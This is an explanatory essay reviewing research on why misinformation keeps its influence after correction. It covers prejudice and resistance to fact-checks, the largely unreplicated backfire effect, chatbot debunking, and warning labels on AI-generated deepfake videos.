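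If people judge from an account they built while reading, the source's credibility should matter only to those who knew it at the time. If they judge later by recalling the claim and the correction, it should also matter to those who learned it afterwards. As the first explanation predicts, credibility mattered only to participants who knew it in advance. Among them, a more credible accuser strengthened the accusation's continued influence about as much as a more credible corrector weakened it. Participants who did not yet know the accuser's credibility accepted the accusation about as readily as those who knew that a journalist had made it. This is worrying for clips that reach people from unfamiliar accounts.

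The researchers also asked participants how they understood the story, once after the accusation and once after the correction. People whose account still included the company's guilt after the correction were more likely to blame the company at the end (a correlation of 0.57), though some of that correlation probably arises because the questions were similar. The corrector's credibility also affected the final answers directly, not only through the reader's account, which the gap explanation doesn't predict. Participants who learned about the credibility late may have forgotten it. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that much of the effect arises when people read the correction, and it counts against explaining the effect by retrieval alone.

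Neither explanation is needed if the reader doubts the correction. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the closet held gas, or odds of 4 to 1. The reader thinks the investigator would report an empty closet 90% of the time if it was empty and 30% of the time if it held gas, perhaps through a mix-up. The correction then has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the odds to 1.33 to 1, or 57%. This reader remembers the correction and has followed Bayes' rule, but is still influenced by the claim. Consistent with this, Buczel and colleagues cite experiments in which corrections worked only when they came from a trustworthy source, whatever its expertise. Some researchers also cite motivated reasoning, especially for claims that touch on politics or prejudice, but the effect also occurs in neutral stories about fires.

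### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, usually report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, or as a correlation, *r*. For two groups of equal size, one converts to the other:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

With a *d* of 0.39, about 65% of people who did not see a correction believe the claim more strongly than the average person who saw one.

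*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) measured how much corrections reduce belief in misinformation. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much influence remains after a correction. The table also includes figures for misinformation about science from Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin's 2023 meta-analysis and from Simmons's (2025) reanalysis of its data, *Meaningless Means #4*. The figures for the first two meta-analyses are converted from *r*.

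| Source | Misinformation | Measure | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and Murphy | All kinds | Correction effect | 0.75 |
| Walter and Murphy | Invented for the experiment | Correction effect | 1.09 |
| Walter and Murphy | Real-world | Correction effect | 0.28 |
| Chan and Albarracin | Science | Correction effect | 0.39 |
| Simmons | Science | Correction effect | 0.48 |
| Simmons | Science | Persistence | 0.39 |
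| Walter and Tukachinsky | All kinds | Persistence | 0.10 |

Corrections lower belief, but they worked nearly four times as well on claims that researchers had invented as on claims already in circulation. A food-stamp clip makes a claim about an event, which is new to everyone who watches it, and a claim about a group, which is decades old. If the pattern carries over, a fact-check should lower belief in the claim about the event much more than belief in the claim about the group.

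In a well-known and much more pessimistic meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracin pooled 245 results from 75 studies of science-relevant misinformation, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They concluded that attempts to debunk it were "on average, not successful". After they corrected some errors, the average effect was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

Simmons explains that the researchers got the number by counting correction effects as positive and persistence as negative, then averaging them. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, then averages the five pounds lost with the five not lost and concludes that the diet did nothing. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

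A little algebra shows how misleading the average can be. If a false claim has a total influence *T* and a correction removes a share *s* of it, the correction effect is *sT* and the persistence is (1 − *s*)*T*. Averaging the first with the negative of the second, in equal numbers, gives:

[sT − (1 − s)T] ÷ 2 = (s − ½)T

A correction that removed half of every claim's influence would score zero, and one that removed all of it would score only half of *T*. Simmons's separate figures of 0.48 and 0.39 suggest that corrections removed a little over half of the influence. That estimate is rough because the two figures come largely from different experiments. Simmons warns against quoting even the separate averages because the studies behind them differ so much.

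Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they never suggested corrections have no effect, and that they had reported the correction effect separately. They wanted to know whether corrections eliminate the influence of misinformation or just reduce it, and only 28% of the experiments measured both the correction effect and the persistence of misinformation. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave weak correction effects unpublished, and those who study persistence seem to leave weak persistence unpublished. Pooling the two kinds of results made the data look more balanced.

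This is a fair reason to distrust the separate figures, which may both be too high, and it may partly explain why persistence is 0.39 in the science data and only 0.10 in Walter and Tukachinsky's. But even if the two biases cancel out, the pooled number does not measure how much a correction helps. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 papers cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections have little or no effect, while Chan and Albarracin found only six.

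Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had met it several times, and when the correction came late. The Atlanta interview showed a Fox 5 microphone, which could make it seem credible, and it circulated in many copies. Community Notes typically appear most of a day after a post. The finding about delay seems to conflict with Johnson and Seifert's experiment, but that was a single small study in which even the "late" correction came within minutes. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, which is one reason to want a full retraction from an outlet such as Fox News as well as a fact-check from someone else.

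### Which remedies work

The gap explanation implies that a correction should work better if it supplies another cause. Readers who learn that arson started the warehouse fire no longer need the gas cylinders to explain it. Hey and colleagues report that supplying another cause usually weakens the retracted claim's influence but often doesn't eliminate it. Connor Desai and Reimers tested this online with 78 people, of whom 21 read a plain correction and 25 read a correction followed by evidence of arson. Both groups relied less on the paint and gas to explain the fire than people who saw no correction, but the experiment was too small to establish whether the evidence of arson helped.

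How a correction presents the real cause of an event seems to matter little. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, ran three experiments with 2,279 people. In one, participants read that arson had caused a wildfire, and later that a fallen, rotten power pole had started it. Some read the correction as a plain statement of the investigation's findings, and others as a story about a fire chief who finds the pole while inspecting the scene. The story worked no better, either immediately or two days later. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, reached a similar conclusion from four experiments.

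Another remedy is to explain where the falsehood came from. Readers may wonder why anyone would have reported paint and gas in an empty closet, and a correction that answers this should be more memorable and easier to accept. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested the idea with 365 people who read the fire story as a series of tweets. Some read only that the claim was false, some that it was a mistake and some that it was a lie. All three corrections reduced use of the claim, with no evidence of a difference between them, and a second experiment gave the same result. The continued influence was much weaker in a new story about a van crash with the same structure, so findings about the warehouse fire may not hold for every event.

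If the tag explanation is right, anything that makes people more alert to the correction should make it work better. Buczel and colleagues tested *inoculation*, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and then shows them a weak version of the misleading argument with its refutation. Participants then read several stories whose corrections came from sources that were expert, trustworthy or both. Inoculation reduced reliance on the false claims only when the source was both expert and trustworthy. It seems to have made people more careful about whom they believed, which helps only if a credible source issues the correction.

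Advance warnings are weaker on average than rebuttals. Walter and Murphy found a correlation with reduced belief of 0.16 for warnings and 0.38 for rebuttals. According to Buczel and colleagues, combining a warning with an alternative causal explanation worked better than either alone, but warning people about a particular falsehood before they meet it is rarely practical.

Dialogue with a chatbot could address both explanations, because a chatbot can offer other causes and repeat the correction for as long as the person keeps talking. In an experiment by Costello and others, people described why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 22%, and the reduction lasted. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without presenting evidence, the effect disappeared.

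Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested whether talking to a chatbot teaches people to spot fakes by themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or AI-generated. They discussed each pair with a web-searching chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged the pair again. Then they judged new pairs alone. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but their unaided accuracy on new pairs was 15.3 points lower in the final session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

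The evidence that participants did not improve is stronger than the evidence that the chatbot harmed them. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants talked to the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. The drop after each conversation may partly reflect tiredness, and the experiment had no group that judged the same pairs without a chatbot. Before the experiment, the researchers also removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants were always right to defer to it, unlike in ordinary use. They asked participants directly whether each item was real, but someone can accept a chatbot's verdict on a clip and still draw on the clip when thinking about the people in it.

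### When the event never happened

In the warehouse experiment, the fire is real within the story and only its cause is false, whereas in the Atlanta interview the whole scene is false. Once a viewer accepts this, there is no sale of food stamps left to explain, so under the gap explanation the claim that the sale happened should have little lasting influence.

The video itself still needs explaining, but the explanation is simple: someone typed a prompt, and platforms pay for clips that provoke a reaction. Explaining where the falsehood came from did not help in the fire experiments, possibly because it left the fire unexplained. It might help more with a fabricated scene, where only the video is left to explain. Unlike a bare "false" label, a fact-check that traces the clip to its maker, as Duke's did, supplies this explanation.

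A viewer may also have used the clip to explain something real, such as why food stamps cost so much. Debunking the clip leaves the cost unexplained, and the stereotype is a ready explanation. A correction would then have to include a better one. About 42 million people receive an average of $177 a month, which comes to roughly $7.4 billion a month, so the number of recipients and an ordinary benefit explain the cost without widespread cheating. Most fact-checks of a clip would leave this out.

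The tag explanation predicts that even the event claim may persist. A viewer who sees someone pay with a benefit card may think of the woman's face and voice, and recalling that she was artificial takes an extra step. Every new clip on the same theme would make this more likely. To test which explanation fits, researchers could show people a fabricated clip, correct it, and ask indirect questions about food stamps. Some participants would also learn why the programme costs what it does, and others would be reminded that the clip was fake. The experiments on fires and waterworks used only text.

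The closest evidence comes from three experiments on false claims about a person, reported in *Did he or didn't he?* (2025). A single invented misdeed badly damaged people's impression of someone. After a retraction, one experiment found a small continued influence and the other two found none, and combining the three gave no conclusive evidence of an effect. The gap explanation would predict this, since a person's character still makes sense without any particular misdeed. But the experiments did not test what happens when the person belongs to a group that readers already have beliefs about, which the researchers suggest might change the result.

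## Whether prejudiced people resist correction more

A viewer who resents Black people on public aid might want the Atlanta interview to be real, and so reject the fact-check. This seems plausible but is hard to test. Prejudiced people may believe a false story more than others do after a correction simply because they believed it more to begin with. They resist the correction more only if it lowers their belief by less than it lowers other people's. To find out, researchers need to measure both groups' belief in the story with and without the correction.

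Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Do people keep believing because they want to?*, designed two experiments to meet this requirement. They studied prejudice against Aboriginal Australians among students at the University of Western Australia, using written news reports and indirect questions like those in the warehouse fire experiment.

### A robbery blamed on Aboriginal men

In the first experiment, 144 students read a report of a liquor store robbery in 14 short messages. For two-thirds of them, the fifth message said police believed the three suspects were Aboriginal. Half of these students later read that police no longer believed this. The other third of the students read that the suspects were Caucasian and saw no correction.

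After half an hour on an unrelated task, the students answered ten questions that they could answer with or without mentioning race. One question was why the shop owner had trouble understanding the attackers. A student could answer that the men spoke an Aboriginal language, which counted as using the false detail, or that they had covered their mouths. If a student wrote that police had first suspected Aboriginal men, but apparently wrongly, the answer did not count as using the false detail.

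The students completed the Attitudes Toward Indigenous Australians scale last, so that it could not prompt them to think about Aboriginal people while answering the other questions. The scale has 18 items and gives a score from 0 to 6, with higher scores for more prejudice. The researchers split the students at the median score, which left 24 in each of six groups.

The table shows the average number of answers that used the false detail. The figures are approximate and derived from the test statistics that Ecker and colleagues published. The letters are those used above for the warehouse experiment.

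| Students | Never read it (*m*) | Read it, then a correction (*c*) | Read it, no correction (*u*) | Correction effect (*u* − *c*) | Persistence (*c* − *m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less prejudiced | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| More prejudiced | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Students used the false detail less after a correction, and more prejudiced students used it more overall. Both differences were statistically significant. There was no significant evidence that more prejudiced students resisted correction more (p = 0.21 for the interaction between prejudice and correction), and the observed difference was in the opposite direction. The correction removed about 1.5 references among the more prejudiced students and 0.7 among the others, which left the two groups almost level. The false detail still influenced both groups after the correction.

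With 24 students in each group, the gap of 0.8 between those two correction effects has a margin of error of about 1.1, so the correction could have worked anywhere from slightly worse to much better for the more prejudiced students. Strong resistance is unlikely among these students, but slight resistance is possible.

The "more prejudiced" students were also not very prejudiced. They averaged 2.9 on the scale, about the same as the 2.85 an earlier survey found among older, less educated residents of the same city. The less prejudiced group averaged 1.3, so the researchers were in effect comparing unusually tolerant students with ordinary Australians.

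The choice of story may have hidden some of the more prejudiced students' resistance to correction. The researchers set it in the Northern Territory, which has a large Aboriginal population, and used Aboriginal place names to encourage references to race. People can know a stereotype without endorsing it, so less prejudiced students may have drawn on it when answering the questions. That would have raised their score after the correction and made the two groups look more alike than they were.

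### An Aboriginal hero

For the second experiment, the researchers screened 728 students and chose 100 from the most and least prejudiced quarters. The groups averaged 4.2 and 1.5 on the scale. The students read about a bank robbery in which a local Aboriginal man persuaded the robber to put down his gun. Half later read a police statement that the man was not Aboriginal.

This time the false detail was more agreeable to the less prejudiced students, and they used it more. They referred to it about 1.6 times on average without a correction and 0.6 times with one. The more prejudiced students averaged 0.84 references without a correction, and only one of them mentioned an Aboriginal hero after a correction. Again, both main effects were significant and the interaction was not. The correction reduced references by about 1.0 among the less prejudiced students and 0.8 among the more prejudiced,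 although the more prejudiced group could not have dropped much further.

The pattern reversed when the story changed, so it is hard to attribute the first result to knowledge of stereotypes alone. The students did show some motivated reasoning about the claim itself. Several of the more prejudiced ones suggested that the Aboriginal man had been the robber's accomplice.

Neither experiment tested strongly prejudiced people reading a correction of a story that confirms their prejudice, which is the case that matters most for stereotyped videos. The story in the first experiment confirmed a stereotype, but the prejudice was moderate. In the second the prejudice was strong, but the correction was welcome to the people who held it.

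A little more evidence comes from an earlier experiment about a plane crash, which the same laboratory had run for another purpose. Some participants read that terrorists had caused the crash, and later that this was wrong. Those who scored high on Islamophobia used the terrorism explanation more than others did, whether or not they read the correction, but the correction reduced its use equally in both groups. Ecker and colleagues treat this as provisional because they made the comparison afterwards and had Islamophobia scores for only some participants.

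All these participants read text, and those in the robbery experiments were students who read the correction within minutes of the claim, in the same report. The robbers' race was also a side detail, whereas the person's group is usually the main point of a stereotyped clip.

### Viewers A and B after a debunk

Even if corrections work equally well on everyone, prejudiced people will still believe the claim more afterwards. Before watching the food-stamp video, viewer A thought the fraud was 60% likely to be common, and viewer B thought it was 20% likely. The video raised these estimates to 75% and 33%. If a fact-check then convinces both viewers that the video is fake, the video no longer counts as evidence. Its likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1, and their estimates return to 60% and 20%.

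| Viewer | Before the video | After the video | After the debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| C | 43% | 60% | 60% |

The correction worked perfectly for both A and B, but their beliefs are still 40 points apart. Debunking the video cannot bring A's belief below 60%, because that 60% did not come from the video. To go lower, A would need evidence about the group claim, such as the fraud rates.

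A third viewer, C, does resist correction. C starts at 43%, or odds of 0.75. The video doubles the odds to 1.5, or 60%, and C then ignores the fact-check. A researcher who surveys people only after the correction will find A and C at 60% and B at 20%. These answers don't distinguish A, who accepted the correction completely, from C, who rejected it, so both look three times as resistant as B.

Opinion polls have this weakness. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) reports that in 2015, 51% of Republicans and 42% of all Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, more than a decade after the government concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks. The difference could mean that Republicans rejected the correction. But they may instead have started out surer that the weapons existed and changed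 their minds as much as anyone else. Ecker and colleagues compared groups with and without a correction because such polls could not settle the matter.

A comparison of this kind can still mislead if researchers only count percentage points. Viewer A, who was 75% sure of the group claim, thought the interview had a 44% chance of being real, and B thought 25%. Suppose a fact-checker is 20 times as likely to call a fake clip fake as to call a real one fake. A verdict of "fake" then divides both viewers' odds that the clip is real by 20, which leaves A at about 4% and B at about 2%. Both gave the verdict the same weight, but A's belief fell by 40 points and B's by 23 because A's started higher. The more prejudiced students in the robbery experiment may have made a larger adjustment for the same reason.

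If a prejudiced viewer trusts fact-checkers less, the verdict will divide that viewer's odds that the clip is real by less than 20. The smaller fall would look like resistance to correction, even if the viewer had no wish to believe the clip.

### Claims about one person and claims about a group

Other researchers had found that attitudes did weaken corrections, and Ecker and colleagues wanted to explain why their own result differed. One earlier study used real news reports from the 2003 Iraq war. People who doubted the official reasons for the war believed a report less if they remembered its retraction. People who accepted the official reasons kept believing reports they had just identified as retracted. But all the retracted reports made the American and allied side look good, so the doubters were giving up stories that did not fit their views.

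Ecker and colleagues suggested that people accept an unwelcome correction as long as it does not require them to change their attitude. A reader can accept that Aboriginal men did not commit this robbery and still believe that they commit most robberies. The same would apply to the Atlanta interview. This would explain why people show little resistance to corrections of claims about an event, and it predicts that they will resist corrections of claims about a group more.

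Ecker and Ang (2019), in *Political Attitudes and the Processing of Misinformation Corrections*, tested the prediction with Australian students and invented stories of political misconduct. Some stories accused an individual politician, while others claimed more generally that politicians from one party were more likely to be involved in misconduct. Party loyalty had little influence on how well a retraction worked for stories about an individual, but it mattered for general claims. It also mattered more when the false claim suited conservatives.

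The next test did not find the same resistance to correction. Ecker, Sze and Andreotta (2020), in *Corrections of Political Misinformation*, recruited 429 Americans who supported either the Democrats or the Republicans. Participants read a false claim that one party's politicians were more likely to commit embezzlement, the same general kind of claim that people had resisted correcting in Australia. Supporters of the two parties differed in how much they relied on the claim, but the retraction worked equally well in every condition. Republicans showed some signs of a stronger emotional reaction than Democrats to claims that did not suit them, but this did not change how well the correction worked.

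One study found that loyalty protects general claims from correction, and another, in a different country with different kinds of participants, failed to repeat the result. Neither team measured prejudice. Claims about a party have the same structure as claims about people on food stamps, but a voter may care less about the honesty of politicians than a hostile viewer cares about a racial stereotype.

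People also showed little sign of resisting corrections to real statements by politicians. Before the 2016 US election, Swire and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, showed people four true and four false statements by Donald Trump. His supporters believed the statements more than other people did, but fact-checks changed both groups' beliefs by similar amounts. Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, ran a similar study with 370 Australians and statements by the leaders of the two main parties. Fact-checks again had similar effects on the left and right. Aird and colleagues point out that many such statements are tangential to what people care about. One was about how long Australians spend commuting, which few voters would see as part of their identity.

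A pooled analysis suggests the opposite. Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 results on political fact-checks from 20,963 participants. On average, the fact-checks improved beliefs by a *d* of 0.29, but people's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge substantially weakened the effect. Fact-checks were also less effective when they refuted only part of a claim, and a fact-check of a stereotyped clip usually refutes only part of what viewers take from it.

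Ecker and colleagues propose reasons why real political claims might be harder to correct than a story invented for a laboratory. People often encounter a real claim that fits their views many times before anyone corrects it, which would strengthen their belief in it. They may also accept a correction privately but refuse to admit it to a researcher. Both could make corrections look less effective among partisans. For a stereotyped clip, earlier exposure seems more important, because the claim about the group is so familiar.

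People may also resist after accepting a correction, when they decide what the facts mean. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about welfare use by Mexican immigrants. They attribute its small effect on attitudes partly to people changing the standard by which they judge the facts.

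### When a falsehood supplies an excuse

The clearest evidence that prejudice can interfere with a correction comes from an American experiment on Black and white politicians. In *Misinformation and the Justification of Socially Undesirable Preferences*, Flynn and Krupnikov (2018) started from the idea that many prejudiced people do not want to seem prejudiced, even to themselves. Voters who dislike a Black candidate from the other party can cite party as their reason, but those who dislike a Black candidate from their own party need another reason, such as a scandal. If the scandal turns out to be false, these voters have the most to lose by accepting the correction.

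A nationally representative sample of 1,031 adults read a short news report alleging that a state legislator had arranged a tax loophole for a campaign donor. The researchers varied the legislator's party and used photographs to vary his race. Half also read a correction, which cited official records showing that another legislator had introduced the loophole and that the beneficiary had never donated to the accused man. Participants then rated the accused legislator on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured racial prejudice by asking people to rate Black and white people on stereotyped traits and subtracting one rating from the other.

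The table shows how much higher the rating was among people who had read the correction.

| Legislator | More prejudiced participants | Less prejudiced participants |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, Black | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.78 |
| Own party, white | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Other party, Black | 1.07 | Significant gain, larger than for the white legislator |
| Other party, white | 0.77 | Significant gain |

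The correction failed among prejudiced participants only in the case where Flynn and Krupnikov had predicted it would. These participants accepted corrections about a Black politician from the other party and a white politician from their own. The prediction makes the result more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards. But only 333 participants were in the more prejudiced group, about 40 per condition, which is few for a result that depends on comparing conditions.

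The experiment also had no group that never read the allegation, so the damage it did cannot be measured. Before any correction, the prejudiced participants rated the Black legislator from their own party somewhat higher than the white one. They may have clung to the allegation, as Flynn and Krupnikov argue, or it may have lowered their opinion of the Black legislator less, leaving less for the correction to repair. Participants rated the legislator himself, and the published comparison does not establish whether they still believed that he had arranged the loophole.

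This could matter for the food-stamp clips, because "they cheat" is a reason to oppose public aid that does not mention race. A viewer who needs such a reason would have a motive to keep believing the clip. But that viewer can usually cite many other stories about welfare fraud, and by Flynn and Krupnikov's logic, people easily give up a falsehood when they have other justifications. Flynn and Krupnikov also doubt that openly racial falsehoods would serve as excuses for people who are embarrassed by prejudice, and they did not test any.

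### The backfire effect

For several years, many people believed that when a falsehood suited people's views, correcting it made them believe it more strongly. The usual explanation for this *backfire effect* is motivated reasoning. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review of the field, describes how people who meet an unwelcome correction may search their memories for arguments against it and end up with more reasons for their original belief than they started with.

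The idea that corrections can backfire became famous through a 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In 2005 and 2006 they ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some articles included a passage refuting it. In two experiments, but not the other three, the refutation increased belief among the students most inclined to accept the claim. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to think that it had them. The most right-wing students reacted similarly to a correction of the claim that President Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue.

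Even the result about Iraq was unstable. Swire and colleagues note that when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006, the correction reduced conservatives' belief in the claim. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by then.

News coverage treated two results out of five as a general rule. Nyhan quotes an ABC News summary saying that people ignore or twist any facts that contradict their beliefs. He writes that the experiments never supported the conclusion that all corrections are counterproductive or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last.

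Much larger experiments then failed to find the effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on more than 10,100 people, using 52 polarised issues on which backfire seemed most likely, and concluded that none of the corrections triggered it. Poynter (2016) reported one exception in an early draft covering 36 issues, the same claim about Iraqi weapons, and the researchers then tried a simpler wording of that correction. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter to test a correction of a claim by Trump about crime, and it made the beliefs of both his supporters and his opponents more accurate.

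*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people, run in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. The experiments tested PolitiFact fact-checks against the original falsehoods, including social media posts and videos, an average of 13 days after each falsehood appeared. Seeing a falsehood raised belief in it by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5 points, and none of the fact-checks backfired.

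The fact-checks therefore left people about six points below those who had seen neither the falsehood nor the correction. Viewer A's belief could not fall below where it started, because debunking the food-stamp video only removed a piece of evidence. PolitiFact refuted claims that some participants already believed, so it could also reduce belief that came from elsewhere.

Coppock and colleagues found a difference between the parties. When the falsehood suited Republicans, the fact-check worked about equally well for both parties. When it suited Democrats, Democrats changed their minds much more than Republicans did. Motivated reasoning predicts the opposite. They suggest that Republicans may have seen more of the falsehoods that suited them before the experiment, or that Democrats may have trusted PolitiFact more.

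The most recent test used real rumours about the 2024 Paris Olympics, including claims about transgender athletes and security threats. In *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) studied 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa before and after the Games. People who had seen a fact-check of a rumour were no more likely to believe it later (d = 0.048), but they were slightly more likely to think that other people believed it (d = 0.125). This could affect sharing, since people are more willing to share an item when they expect others to agree with it.

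The original results may be partly due to how belief was measured. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, which reports a failure to replicate a different backfire result, explains that researchers have linked such findings to measuring belief with a single question. Answers to one question vary a good deal by chance, so if researchers divide participants by ideology and examine each group separately, a small group will occasionally appear to believe the false claim more after a correction.

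Nyhan now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice", and Wack and colleagues describe a growing consensus that they are rare. One of the few exceptions, cited by Wack and colleagues, is an experiment by Reinero and others in which fact-checks were more likely to backfire when they came from members of the opposing political side. A correction of an anti-migrant clip could backfire in this way if it came from a politician the viewer already disliked.

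Nyhan argues that false beliefs survive because the effects of corrections often fade and because politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the claims. One of his examples is the myth that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, which appealed to Republicans and to people with negative racial attitudes. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose immediately, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. National polls do not show whether prejudiced people were the ones who changed their minds and then changed back. A poll taken a year after a correction also cannot distinguish a population that accepted it and then returned to its old belief from one that never accepted it.

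## What warnings and AI labels change

Most corrections discussed so far reached people after they had seen the falsehood. A platform can also attach a notice to a fake before anyone watches it, so that viewers never form a false belief that needs correcting. A *specific warning* is a notice that a particular item is fake, while a *generic warning* only reminds people that fakes exist. If a fabrication influences people only by fooling them, and they believe a specific warning about it, the warning should remove that influence completely.

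### A fake confession

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans read about a fictional local government official called John Carter, then watched a minute of what looked like secret filming in a bar, in which Carter admits to taking a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by filming an actor and swapping his face for another man's, so they could also show the real recording. A control group watched the real recording with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

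Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), and explained their rating. The midpoint meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. The table shows the results for the 275 people, with 34 to 48 in each group.

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty from the video |
|---|---|---|---|
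| Confession drowned out (control) | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real recording | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real recording | Generic | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real recording | Specific, and untrue | 1.29 | 65.8% |

In the warehouse experiment, *u* is 2.14, *c* is 0.62 and *m* is −0.29, so the specific warning removed 1.52 points of the deepfake's influence (*u* − *c*) and left 0.91 (*c* − *m*), a little over a third. Measured by the share of people who judged Carter guilty from the video, nearly half of the influence remained.

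The 175-person experiment gave a similar result. After a specific warning, 53.3% judged Carter guilty because of the deepfake, compared with 12.0% in the control group, and warned viewers also thought him less suitable for public office. In the 223-person experiment, British participants watched a newer kind of fake, a wholly AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. A specific warning reduced the share who believed her guilty because of the video from 87.5% to 56.0%. That experiment had no control group, so it is unclear how many would have suspected her anyway.

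The generic warning lowered guilt ratings about as much as the specific one, but apparently in a different way. People who read it were no more likely than unwarned people to think the deepfake was fake. They seem to have come to trust video less in general, since the same warning also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched the real recording. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings for this reason.

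Some people relied on the video even though they accepted that it was fake. Across the three experiments, 129 people who had read a warning before the deepfake said afterwards that it was a deepfake, but 64 of them still judged the person guilty at least partly because of what the video showed.

Some of that acceptance was weak, however, because the researchers grouped people who answered "maybe yes" with those who answered "probably" or "definitely". Suppose a viewer thinks the video is 70% likely to be fake, and that Carter is 50% likely to be guilty if it is. If a real confession would prove guilt, the viewer should think Carter 65% likely to be guilty (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50%), so "maybe guilty" is a reasonable answer. Average ratings among people who accepted that the video was fake ranged from 0.43 to 0.87, just below "maybe yes", and this kind of doubt could account for much of that.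 It cannot explain why anyone who was certain the video was fake still cited the confession.

Viewers also relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. In the 275-person experiment, 28 of the 34 people who watched the deepfake after a specific warning called it fake. When they explained why, 12 of the 28 mentioned the warning and 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw. Newer generators leave fewer of these flaws.

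Clark and Lewandowsky note that because Carter is a fictional character, participants may have taken the deepfake confession as part of the plot, much as film viewers consider a villain guilty even though they know the film is invented. The researchers found no sign of this in the written explanations, but a participant could have written "He admitted that he took the money" whether or not they interpreted the confession this way.

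### A fake witness

Clark and Lewandowsky then joined a larger study, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, with two experiments of 1,250 people each in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash in an account that quoted a fictional politician, Christian Whittaker, complaining about the dangerous road. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast guest claiming she saw Whittaker driving the car. Half of the viewers were first shown a warning, for at least five seconds, that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false". A control group read only the account of the crash.

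In both experiments, the warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but every group that watched the video still rated him guiltier than the control group did. The samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The story was fictional, so the caveat about plots applies here too.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the gap explanation of continued influence may account for the remaining effect. The account of the crash names no other driver, so a participant who discards the accusation no longer knows who caused it. This would fit the earlier experiments in which a retracted misdeed had little lasting effect on people's impression of someone. Researchers could test the idea with a warning that also identifies the real driver.

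One experiment tested whether discrediting the witness would strengthen the warning. A voiceover introduced her as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Participants who heard about the convictions thought Whittaker less guilty, but the warning made less difference to them. It explained about 6% of the variation in guilt ratings when the witness was introduced as a doctor and about 1% when she was introduced as a fraudster, probably because a discredited witness had less influence left to remove. Together, the warning and the discrediting only halved the video's effect, compared with its effect on unwarned viewers who thought the witness was a doctor. Spearing and colleagues do not propose such attacks as a remedy, because they could harm a real person's reputation over words that person never said.

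The other experiment changed the witness's accent. British participants believed her more when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because listeners in earlier research had tended to find foreign accents less trustworthy. Participants who heard the Indian accent gave Whittaker higher guilt ratings, found the video more reliable and were less likely to think it a deepfake, although accent explained only about 1% of the variation in guilt ratings. The warning worked about equally well for both accents.

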